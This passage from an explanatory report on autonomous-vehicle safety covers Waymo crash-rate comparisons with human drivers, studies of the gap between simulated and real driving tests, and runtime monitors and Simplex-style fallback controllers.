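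These figures come from Waymo, but the company publishes the underlying data and other researchers can repeat the calculation. Waymo's researchers also wrote the peer-reviewed studies behind the method. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. The reduction in injury crashes has stayed close to 80% while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

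In 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. For human drivers, Collision Repair Mag gives 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion miles. The rates are 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. The uncertainty in a count of 64 gives an interval of roughly 60% to 76% for that reduction. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

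The rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result means little, because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there during the study. At the average human rate for the four cities, drivers would have about two crashes over that distance.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

Many minor crashes never reach the police, whereas US regulators require driverless operators to report even slight contact. Waymo therefore raises the injury crash rate for human drivers, using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. This correction may be wrong for particular cities. Without it, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still 74% lower.

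IIHS instead had to decide which of the crashes in operators' reports would normally lead to a police report. Such decisions can be wrong, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found when it used a language model to make similar ones. Of the crashes where the operator had named a police agency, the model classified 46% as not reportable because their written descriptions never mentioned the police. If IIHS had missed as many Waymo crashes as it counted, the total would be 128, and Waymo's crash rate would still be 37% below the human rate.

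Driverless taxis also often have nobody inside to injure. Among crashes that met Jang's severity threshold, someone was hurt in 66% of those involving human drivers and 28% of those involving driverless cars. The figure was 44% when the driverless car had a passenger, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap. The injury figures therefore don't measure driving skill alone. Empty cars don't explain the airbag figures, because a Waymo car's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%.

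Another objection is that the average driver is too easy a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Nobody has a reliable count of the miles that sober, attentive people drive, so a comparison with them would need a different kind of evidence.

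Critics can also make the benchmark too hard unintentionally. A collision between two human drivers counts as one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts its own vehicles, so comparing its figure with the crash rate makes its cars look about 1.8 times as dangerous as they should.

None of these corrections comes close to removing the difference. Even at the top of its interval, Waymo's injury-crash rate is 0.78 per million miles, so the human benchmark would have to be almost five times too high for the two to be equal. Readers can reasonably treat the reduction in injury crashes as established for Waymo's past driving on ordinary streets in its main cities. The serious-injury result rests on only three crashes and omits cases for which Waymo could not obtain a police report, but ten more serious-injury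 crashes would still leave the total 78% below the human figure. The benchmarks exclude freeways, these cities have little snow, and the results do not cover other companies' cars.

Waymo pools crash data from all its software releases, so the average could hide a bad recent one. A large fleet can quickly check a single release's injury record. To show that it is better than human drivers, a release needs about 800,000 miles without an injury crash, or about 14 million without a serious-injury crash. The fleet would cover either distance in less than a month at its average pace in the first half of 2026. A release as safe as the average so far would have a few minor-injury crashes in that time, so the test would have to allow for some, but the distances would still be practical.

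### Deaths

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test its effect on deaths, and it does not report deaths separately from serious injuries. It has driven almost the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Any death in a crash involving a Waymo car would raise the number of miles needed, whoever caused the crash. The table uses the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Its last column gives the chance that a fleet five times safer than human drivers would have no more than the stated number of deaths over that distance.

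| Deaths observed | Miles needed for 95% confidence | Chance that a fleet five times safer passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 55% |
| 1 | 435 million | 75% |
| 2 | 578 million | 87% |

A test requiring 275 million failure-free miles would therefore fail almost half of all fleets five times safer than human drivers. At its pace in early 2026, Waymo would reach 578 million miles around the end of 2027. But the national rate for human drivers covers motorways, country roads and motorcycles, so it is a poor match for taxis on city streets. If the correct human rate for those streets is half as high, all the required distances double.

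The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since many of the same crashes cause both. It does not show how much deaths would fall, because so small a sample could miss a rare kind of fatal crash. Waymo also cites a study that reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the simulation matches real driving.

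Part of the RAND report's pessimism is therefore out of date, because a company can now use fleet data to measure injury rates that looked impractical to measure in 2016. But Waymo collected most of these miles by carrying passengers on public streets. Before a new car has such a record, its developer still has to decide whether to release it.

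## The gap between simulation and the real environment

Developers who do not yet have a fleet record rely heavily on simulation, because a computer can repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times without hurting anyone. As with a proof, the results depend on how well the model matches the machine and the street. The difference between what happens in a simulation and in the corresponding real situation is called the reality gap. Some methods assume that the model matches. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta's *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework* treats the simulator as the "ground truth" for judging whether a car met its requirements.

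### The simulation loop

A simulated drive repeats four steps many times a second. The simulator calculates what the car's sensors would measure from its current position. The driving software turns these measurements into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. A model of the vehicle calculates how the car responds. Finally, the simulator moves the pedestrians and other vehicles.

Each step depends on the one before, so a small error can grow. If a simulated car's brakes respond a tenth of a second too early at 50 km/h, it stops 1.4 metres before the point where the real car would. Its camera then has a different view of the crossing, so the software may make a different decision, and after a few seconds the simulated drive may have little in common with the real one.

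*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) divides a test set-up into six components. The table gives examples of how each could go wrong at the crossing.

| Component | What it covers | A possible difference |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Road, weather and light | The simulated road is dry and the real one is wet |
| Other road users | People, vehicles and how they behave | The simulated woman walks steadily and the real one hesitates |
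| Perception | Sensors and the data they deliver | The simulated camera has no glare on its lens |
| Localization | The car's estimate of its own position and motion | The software receives the exact position instead of an estimate that is a metre out |
| Actuation | Steering, throttle, brakes and vehicle motion | The simulated brakes are new and the real ones are worn |
| Computing hardware | The computer and the control software on it | A desktop computer reacts faster than the one in the car |

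Any of these can be real while the others are simulated. A car's own computer, for instance, can process images of a virtual street.

### False confidence, false alarms and chance

If driving in the simulator is easier than driving on real roads, a car can pass in simulation and fail in reality. This false confidence can put a dangerous car on the road. A simulator that is harder than real roads produces false alarms, which are failures that would not happen in reality. Engineers then spend time on faults the car doesn't have, and may make a good controller worse while trying to fix it.

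A simulator can give false confidence about some scenes and false alarms about others, even when its overall failure rate matches the real one. Suppose 10 of 100 scenes end in a collision in simulation and 10 do so on a test track, but only five do so in both. The simulator missed five collisions that happened on the track and predicted five that did not. An engineer who uses a simulator to find particular faults therefore has to compare simulated and real results scene by scene.

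Two runs of the same simulated test can also end differently, perhaps because messages between programs arrive at slightly different times. This random variation is easy to mistake for the reality gap. If a car crashes half the time in a given scene, both on the street and in a perfect simulator, one real run and one simulated run will disagree half the time even though there is no gap. Researchers need to repeat both the real and the simulated test to distinguish random variation from a gap.

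### A small car in four kinds of test

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) measured the gap with a Donkey Car, a small self-driving vehicle popular with researchers, and its digital twin, a virtual copy of the car and its track. The car carries a camera and a depth sensor that, like a short-range lidar, measures distances with light. It drove past two obstacles on a laboratory track about four metres square, while motion-capture cameras recorded its position to within a millimetre.

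The researchers tested two driving systems. The modular system uses the depth sensor. One program finds obstacles, another plans a path around them, and a third steers. The end-to-end system is a single neural network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. It learned from 50 laps recorded in the real laboratory.

There were four kinds of test:

- In software simulation, the car, its sensors and the track are all virtual.
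- In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real car moves around the room, but its software receives simulated sensor data for wherever the car happens to be.
- In mixed reality, the real car uses its real sensors, and a program inserts virtual obstacles into their data.
- In real runs, everything is physical.

On an easy course, with both obstacles on straight stretches, neither system failed in any kind of test. On the harder course, one obstacle stood on a bend and the other just after it. The researchers also took the car to a second room, with a different track and a background that the network had never seen. The table shows the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

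| System and course | Real | Software simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, second room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |
| End-to-end, second room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

On the harder course, software simulation gave false confidence about the modular system and false alarms about the end-to-end one. In the second room, it gave false confidence about the end-to-end system. An engineer could not have corrected these results by assuming the simulator always underestimated or always overestimated risk.

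To find out why the modular system failed, the researchers bypassed its perception and gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles instead of estimates from the depth sensor's data. The system then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, and the separation between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25. Its planning and steering were good enough for the course, so the failures in the real runs must have come from perception, which picked up the obstacles too late. The simulated sensor data had been too clean to cause this problem.

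The end-to-end network never produces a list of obstacles, so testers cannot bypass its perception, but the vehicle-in-the-loop runs help identify why it failed. These runs used the car's real motor and tyres, and the network still failed all five times. The failures stopped when the researchers switched to real images with virtual obstacles, which suggests that the simulated images were the cause. On a scale of image similarity where 1 means identical, the simulated images scored only 0.21 against the real camera's, so they were very unlike the network's training data. In the second room, the unfamiliar real background probably confused the network, and the simulation lacked whatever was confusing about it.

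The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. Given the same throttle commands for three seconds, it travelled 3.74 metres on average, while the real car travelled 2.87. The real car's average turning radius was 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 metres to the left, while the simulated car's was 0.98 metres in both directions. These large errors did not decide the modular system's results on the harder course, where it completed every run in both simulation and reality once it had the obstacles' locations. This suggests that the size of a discrepancy is a poor guide to whether it will change a test's result.

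With samples this small, a split as lopsided as four failures to none would happen about 8% of the time even if the modular system's true failure rates were the same in reality and in simulation. For the end-to-end system, the figure is 10% in the second room but below 1% on the harder course, so those false alarms are the firmest result. The match between reality and mixed reality is less certain than it looks in the table, because four failures in eight runs are consistent with any true rate from 16% to 84%. Mixed reality also had a built-in advantage, since most of every image came from the real camera.

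The study used one small car, two indoor tracks and a simulator without photorealistic graphics. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco accept that this setup may have exaggerated the gap. They expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, though to a different degree.

### A full-size car and a pedestrian dummy

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, made a similar comparison with a Lincoln saloon that ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They tested it at GoMentum Station, a Californian test site, and in a detailed virtual copy of the site. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, stops partway and then walks on. Cases differ only in when the pedestrian sets off, how far she walks before stopping and how long she hesitates. On the track, a motor pulled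 a dummy across the road. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which would put her 40 centimetres from the front bumper.

A search program tried 1,294 cases in simulation, and about 2% were unsafe. The researchers chose seven cases and ran each several times on a track.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
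| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Comfortably safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The track results matched the simulation in 62.5% of runs of cases it had classed as unsafe and 93.3% of runs of cases it had classed as safe. In one run, the car hit the dummy. The simulation was clearly useful for choosing track tests, since a random choice of cases would probably have produced fewer failures. Track tests are expensive, and setting up the equipment alone took eight people half a day.

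The simulation is much weaker as evidence of safety. Of the 15 track runs of cases that passed in simulation, one was unsafe, which is compatible with a false-confidence rate (the share of simulated passes that are unsafe on the track) anywhere from 0.2% to 32%. Even a low rate matters, because passes far outnumber failures in the simulator. If the track results held for all 1,294 cases, about 16 of the 26 simulated failures and 85 of the 1,268 passes would be unsafe on the track. The figure of 85 is surely too high, since two-thirds of the safe runs came from cases that resembled failures. But even a rate of 1.3% would mean the simulator missed about 16 dangerous cases, as many as it correctly identified.

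Individual runs could differ a great deal. In one case, the distance to the pedestrian was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres in one of the track runs. In another, it ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres across five track runs. Some of this variation came from the equipment, because a person had to start the pedestrian dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

To separate the gap from such differences in timing, the researchers took four track runs with good position records, entered the timings measured on the track into the simulator, and ran each case five times. They compared the drives by Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst deviation between two drives in space or time. The distance is 1 if two drives are identical except that one is a metre off at a single point, or a second late throughout.

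The average distance between a track run and its simulations ranged from 5.1 to 10.9, and the average distance among the simulations from 1.1 to 3.7. The gap was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the random variation, depending on the run. The simulator always gives the same output for the same input, so the random variation must have come from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not fully account for a slight uphill slope.

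If the Skorokhod distance between real and simulated drives never exceeds a certain amount, a case that passes in simulation with a larger margin will pass in reality too. The two comfortably safe cases passed with margins of 2.95 and 3.45 metres, but the drives differed by 5 or more, so even these margins were too small. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulation was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

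They also looked for the causes of the six unsafe track runs. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. They attributed the other four to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding and going first. Better simulated images would therefore not address most of these failures, unlike those of the small car's network.

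### When two simulators disagree

Developers without a test track can still compare simulators with each other. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) compared two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, by using both to test a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. A search algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting point, direction and speed to look for collisions and near misses. The researchers kept the scene minimal, with a straight road, one car, one pedestrian and no buildings.

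The algorithm produced 400 close encounters in each simulator. The warning system missed the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan encounters and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC ones. The researchers then ran each simulator's encounters in the other simulator.

| Original simulator | Missed pedestrians | Still missed in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

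In 106 of the PreScan failures that Pro-SiVIC did not reproduce, the car and pedestrian no longer came close, so the two simulators differed in basic motion. In the other 45, they still came close, but the system detected the pedestrian. In another 38 encounters, the system detected the pedestrian in PreScan but missed her in Pro-SiVIC. In both simulators, the system failed in close encounters at 72 km/h or more, but the other conditions under which it failed mostly differed. The study did not use a real car, so it cannot show which simulator was closer to reality.

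A second simulator is an easy way to catch errors peculiar to the first. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that searching with several simulators at once finds more failures that don't depend on a single simulator, and recommends rechecking every failure in a second one. In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), two simulators together predicted failures better than either did alone, but the failures were those of a small car's digital twin, which is another simulation. Two simulators can also omit the same thing, such as glare on the lens, in which case their results will match but both be wrong.

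### From a simulated failure rate to a real one

Suppose a car completes a million simulated crossings without a collision. The zero-failure bound then gives 95% confidence that its collision rate in the simulator is at most 3 in a million. How well this bound applies to real crossings depends on how much they differ from the simulated ones.

Let p(r) be the probability of a particular run r in the simulator, and q(r) its probability in reality. Some runs are more likely in reality than in the simulator. The total variation distance d adds up the differences for those runs:

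d = Σ (q(r) − p(r)), over all runs r for which q(r) > p(r)

Now consider only the runs that end in a collision. The real collision rate minus the simulated one equals the sum of q(r) − p(r) over those runs. This sum is largest if the collisions are exactly the runs that are more likely in reality, and in that case it equals d. Therefore

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + d

Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the differences for runs that are more likely in the simulator also add up to d. The real rate therefore cannot be more than d below the simulated rate either. An example with three kinds of run shows that the limit can be reached.

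| Kind of run | Simulator | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody steps out | 90% | 89.5% |
| Someone steps out and the car stops | 10% | 9.5% |
| Someone steps out in low sun and the car hits them | 0% | 1% |

Only the last kind of run is more likely in reality than in simulation, so d is 0.01. The collision rate is zero in simulation and 1% in reality.

With this value of d, a million clean simulated runs support an upper bound of 0.000003 + 0.01, or about 1%, on the real collision rate. A billion clean runs would support about the same bound, because extra simulated runs reduce only the first term.

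The true rate may be far below this limit. Perhaps real pedestrians wear more red coats than simulated ones, and the car detects red coats well. But to claim a lower rate, the developers need evidence that the differences are harmless.

Calculating d is not easy either. If the description of a run includes every pixel of every image, no simulated run will exactly match a real one, so d is 1 and the limit is useless. Engineers can describe runs more coarsely, for instance by speeds and distances, and the limit still holds if the description shows whether there was a collision. The coarsest such description is "collision" or "no collision", but d is then the difference between the simulated and real collision rates, which is what the engineers were trying to find.

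A more practical approach is to run the same crossings in both worlds. Every real failure either also fails in simulation or is a case of false confidence, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of false confidence

The rate of false confidence here is its share of all paired runs, and the crossings must represent those the car will meet in service. If 300 pairs include no false confidence, the zero-failure bound puts the rate below 1%. To lower the bound to 3 in a million, the developers would need a million real crossings. If the car completed that many without failure, they could show its safety without a simulator.

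Simulation can still reduce the number of real tests needed to estimate an average, such as how hard the car brakes. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues mention Sim2Val, which pairs simulated and real measurements and applies control variates, a statistical technique that uses the simulator's results to explain part of the variation in the real ones. If simulated and real measurements have a correlation of 0.9, and simulated runs cost almost nothing, engineers need only 19% as many real runs for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.3, they need 91% as many. For rare collisions, they would struggle to measure the correlation.

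### Ways to narrow the gap

Most research on the gap aims to reduce it. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues searched 4,195 publications and found 235 relevant studies. Of these, 179 proposed or tested a remedy, and some used more than one.

| Remedy | Studies |
|---|---|
| Real vehicles, sensors, computers or people in the test | 56 |
| Sensor data or scenes generated by learned models and similar tools | 41 |
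| Better models of how other road users behave | 29 |
| Reconstruction from driving logs, crash reports or maps | 28 |
| Better physical models of sensors | 28 |
| Driving policies or controllers adapted for transfer to real vehicles | 13 |

Engineers calibrate a simulator by measuring the real machine and adjusting the simulator until it gives the same values. This works within the conditions they measured but may not work outside them. The Donkey Car's simulator matched right turns much better than left turns, and the researchers suspect that someone had calibrated it on right turns only. A braking model fitted on dry asphalt may be very accurate there but a poor guide to braking on a road covered in leaves.

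Reconstruction starts from real events, as in Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, so nobody has to guess whether the scene is plausible. But a plain replay becomes unreliable when the new software acts differently from the original driver, because other road users repeat their recorded movements. Suppose a car in the log braked late and the driver behind braked later still. If the new software brakes a second earlier, the car behind will hit it in the replay, which is a false alarm because a real driver would have reacted. A replay can also make the software look safer than it is. If a cyclist swerved to avoid the original car, she will swerve again in the replay, even if the new software gives her no warning of what it is about to do.

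Some researchers train models of road users that react to the autonomous car in simulation. These models can learn from recorded traffic, but recordings mostly show how people behave around human drivers, so engineers have to check the model of the people as well as the car.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing can reveal, for example, that the car's actual computer takes too long to process a crowded scene, but it does not fix errors in the simulated sensors and road users. Putting the whole vehicle in the loop also makes the motion realistic, but the small car's network still failed every such run on the harder course because its images were still artificial.

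Mixed reality did best in that study, and it lets engineers test near-collisions with a virtual pedestrian on an empty track. But its virtual obstacles do not line up perfectly with real ones in the camera image. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco measured the alignment on a scale where 1 is a perfect overlap. A single obstacle 40 centimetres away scored 0.81, while two obstacles 160 centimetres away, towards the edges of the image, scored 0.29. Tests with a real vehicle also run no faster than real time, so a thousand one-minute crossings take almost 17 hours on one car. The researchers therefore suggest using software simulation for broad coverage and the more realistic set-ups for selected cases.

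### Learned simulators

Learned simulators are meant to produce realistic sensor data without a vehicle. Some use generative adversarial networks, in which one network turns simulated images into realistic ones and a second is trained to distinguish them from photographs. Diffusion models produce an image by removing noise step by step, guided by a description of the scene. Neural rendering fits a three-dimensional representation to recorded images, then uses it to show the scene from new camera positions. A learned world model also predicts how the scene changes when the car steers or brakes, so it can handle much of the simulation loop.

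These methods address the problem that caused the end-to-end network to fail in simulation. But Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco warn that generated images can contain artefacts and invented details, and that better images do not correct errors in the vehicle's motion. A generator may produce a convincing street scene but invalidate the test by turning a pedestrian's legs into part of a shadow. Rare scenes are a particular concern, as they were with the taxiing aircraft's image generator, because they are often the scenes developers most want to simulate.

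For a safety decision, whether the car passes and fails in the same scenes in a learned simulator as it would on the street matters more than how realistic the simulator's images look. Many studies judge simulators by their images, but a generated image may look much better without changing what the car does. A delay of a few hundredths of a second may decide whether the car stops in time.

### Evidence that remedies preserve verdicts

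Few of the 235 studies measured whether the verdicts stayed the same. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues grouped the studies by what they measured, and a study could be in several groups.

| What the study measured | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed or path | 96 |
| Vehicle motion, such as acceleration or steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes | 34 |

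Within the last group, 26 studies measured collisions and eight measured passes and failures or how often the system had to hand over control. Only 61 of the 235 studies used measurements from at least two groups, and three used all four. Even a study that measured both image quality and collisions may not have shown that better images changed the number of collisions. The reviewers could not determine how many studies traced a difference in the sensor data to a changed verdict.

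The choice of comparison also limits the evidence. In 55 studies, the comparison used real content for the scene, the sensing and the control of the car. Fifty of these included physical experiments, and the other five relied on recordings. A recording can show whether simulated lidar data look right, but not what would have happened if the car had braked earlier. Fifteen studies proposed a remedy without substantively testing it. Seven studies worked on localization, which received the least attention of the six components, and none treated it as the main part of the gap.

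The review does not show that the remedies fail, because most of the studies did not address what a developer needs to know when deciding on a release. A company with a large fleet may also have compared thousands of real drives with their simulated versions without publishing the results, and the review would have missed this because it covers only peer-reviewed papers. However, outsiders cannot give a simulator credit for evidence they have not seen, and 188 of the published studies released no code, data or other materials.

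Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues call for datasets that pair real and simulated runs and report all four combinations of pass and fail. The track experiment at GoMentum Station already provides a small example. Of its 23 runs, 14 were safe both in simulation and on the track, five were unsafe in both, three were unsafe only in simulation, and one was unsafe only on the track. Developers with several hundred such pairs from the streets where their car will operate could put a useful upper limit on how often a simulated pass is wrong.

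## Monitors and fallback manoeuvres during operation

A runtime monitor only has to assess the situation the car is in now, whereas proofs, mileage counts and simulations are used to predict how the car will behave in situations it has not yet met. In rain, for example, the monitor can use the braking the car achieved a minute ago instead of a design-stage figure. If a check fails, the car performs a fallback manoeuvre, such as stopping.

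Another reason for monitoring is that engineers can often verify a small monitor and a simple backup controller even when the main controller is too complex to verify (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). That proof holds whatever the main controller does, so they don't have to repeat it after every update to its software. Hobbs and colleagues add that a monitor cannot replace justified confidence in the main controller, and should instead add to that confidence.

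### From a rule to a monitor

Runtime verification starts from a precise rule, often in the same kind of temporal logic that model checkers use. A program translates the rule into a small state machine that runs in the car. Take the rule that whenever someone is on the crossing, the car must be stationary or the crossing must be empty within three seconds. The monitor needs a clock and three states:

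- Clear: if someone is on the crossing and the car is moving, start the clock and go to Timing.
- Timing: if the car stops or the crossing empties, go back to Clear. If the clock passes three seconds, go to Breach.
- Breach: raise the alarm.

The monitor might read the car's speed and its list of detected people ten times a second. It has to keep track of only its current state and the clock. But it checks only the rule as written, so a car that stopped for an instant and then drove at the pedestrian for two seconds would not trigger the alarm.

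For some rules, no monitor can detect a breach. *SOTER* (2018), which presents a programming framework for safe robots, gives the example of a surveillance drone that must visit every point on its route infinitely often. However long the drone goes without visiting a point, it could still go there later, so no finite flight breaks the rule. An engineer who wants to monitor such a rule has to add a deadline to it.

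Alarms can also come too late. A car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres in three seconds, so it may have hit a pedestrian before the monitor reports a breach. To prevent harm, the monitor has to act while the car can still avoid the collision.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture combines an advanced controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that switches between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it satisfies all the safety constraints, and as recoverable if the trusted controller can keep the system safe from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but it is not recoverable because nothing can prevent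 the crash.

The decision module must therefore switch while the state is still recoverable, allowing for what could happen before its next check. For a car, as in Selvaraj and colleagues' repaired controller, this means it must still be able to stop after accelerating as hard as it can until the next check. Suppose a car is moving at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. It can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, and the trusted controller brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the module checks every half second, it has to switch when the gap falls below 13.9 metres. If it checks every tenth of a second, it can wait until the gap is 8.4 metres.

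A drone in *SOTER on ROS* (2020) uses a simpler test. Its decision module checks the next few points on the planned route. If any is too close to a wall, the safe controller flies the drone back to the middle of the space. The module can also return control to the advanced controller once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes. Designers usually require a larger margin for switching back, so that the two controllers don't alternate rapidly at the boundary.

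The recoverable states of a complicated machine are hard to work out. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as the main constraint on a good switching rule. If engineers underestimate the recoverable region, the trusted controller takes over too often, and if they overestimate it, the switch may come too late.

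*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that checks the backup controller's commands during operation, so the controller doesn't have to be proved safe in advance and can even be a neural network. In one case study, the method provably prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, although the neural networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

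Both the decision module and the trusted controller have to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If a fault in the operating system crashes the decision module or the trusted controller, Simplex no longer protects the system.

The same approach has worked in aircraft with a human as the main controller. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to crash, levelled its wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This approach suits ground avoidance unusually well because the ground doesn't move and the same manoeuvre nearly always helps, whereas a car at a junction must avoid moving traffic, and the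 manoeuvre it needs depends on the situation.

### Shields and filters for learned controllers

A shield blocks unsafe actions that a learned controller proposes. The highway network that Prebet and colleagues tested ran after training with a shield based on a ModelPlex check. Hobbs and colleagues note that the term also covers protection during reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. The shield replaces any proposed action that would lead to a state from which safety is no longer guaranteed, so a real robot can learn without crashing. But a controller that has never experienced the results of its unsafe choices may keep making them, and would then still need the shield after training.

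A filter changes the proposed command as little as possible instead of switching to a backup. In the obstacle example with half-second checks, suppose the gap is 13 metres and a network requests an acceleration of 2. The Simplex rule would start full braking, because 13 is less than 13.9. A filter can calculate that an acceleration of 1 is still safe:

10 × 0.5 + ½ × 1 × 0.5² + 10.5² / (2 × 7) = 13 metres

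It therefore reduces the request from 2 to 1, and the passengers notice nothing. The calculation uses the same braking strength and measured gap as the Simplex rule, so it fails in the same way if either value is wrong.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

The methods described so far need a rule for what counts as dangerous. Another approach is to detect inputs unlike those in the training data, because a network is more likely to make mistakes on them. One common detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It learns to do this well for ordinary driving data, so a large difference between the input and the reconstruction suggests that the car has met something new.

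Unfamiliarity is not a reliable sign of danger, though. A carnival float may look like nothing in the training data yet be easy to avoid, while an ordinary car that pulls out too soon can cause a crash. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Ferreira and colleagues that recommends judging monitors by whether they catch wrong predictions.

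Leahy and colleagues also note that a car may have left the conditions it was designed for, or that its description of those conditions may be wrong. Neither monitors nor detectors of unfamiliar inputs are designed to check whether a system's model still fits the system and its surroundings. One monitor can also depend on another. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) tests a monitor for perception errors but assumes that a separate monitor already detects when the car leaves its operational design domain.

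### Missed dangers and needless stops

Suppose the main system makes 100 dangerous errors per million hours. If the fallback always works, a monitor that misses 2% of these errors leaves 2 unhandled per million hours. If the monitor misses 40% because it relies on the same failed camera as the main system, 40 go unhandled.

False alarms add up because the monitor checks so often. At ten checks a second, it makes 36,000 an hour. If 1 in 100,000 checks gives a false alarm, the car makes 0.36 needless stops an hour, or about one every three hours. It therefore makes about 3,600 needless stops for every dangerous error.

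Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević warn in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation* that sudden needless braking can cause a crash if the driver behind doesn't expect it. In the example, the monitor that misses 2% of dangerous errors prevents 98 of them per million hours but causes 360,000 needless stops. If more than about one in 3,700 of those stops led to an equally serious crash, the monitor would do more harm than good.

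Engineers can raise the alarm threshold, but the monitor then misses more dangers. They can also require three alarms in a row, which adds a delay of two-tenths of a second. This filters out isolated errors but not a reflection that lasts several seconds.

Mehmed and colleagues address a different cause of false alarms. In their design, the main system plans a path, and a simpler monitor checks that the path lies entirely within the space it classifies as free. Suppose a car 2 metres wide has to pass through a 3-metre gap. The main system allows for a 20-centimetre error on each side, which leaves 2.6 metres free. The less precise monitor allows for 60 centimetres on each side, which leaves only 1.8, so it rejects a safe path. They propose sending the monitor's estimate to the main system, which then plans only within the space that both classify as free. The car may have to take a less comfortable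 route as a result. They proved that this prevents such false alarms in an abstract model whose parts fail independently and one at a time.

### Monitors tested on driving software

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) measured missed dangers and false alarms with Apollo in the CARLA simulator. Apollo processed simulated sensor data, so its perception could make mistakes. In one set of tests, six other vehicles cut in and braked on a highway, and in the other, five vehicles crossed and turned at a junction. The researchers counted a moment as dangerous if a collision followed within three seconds.

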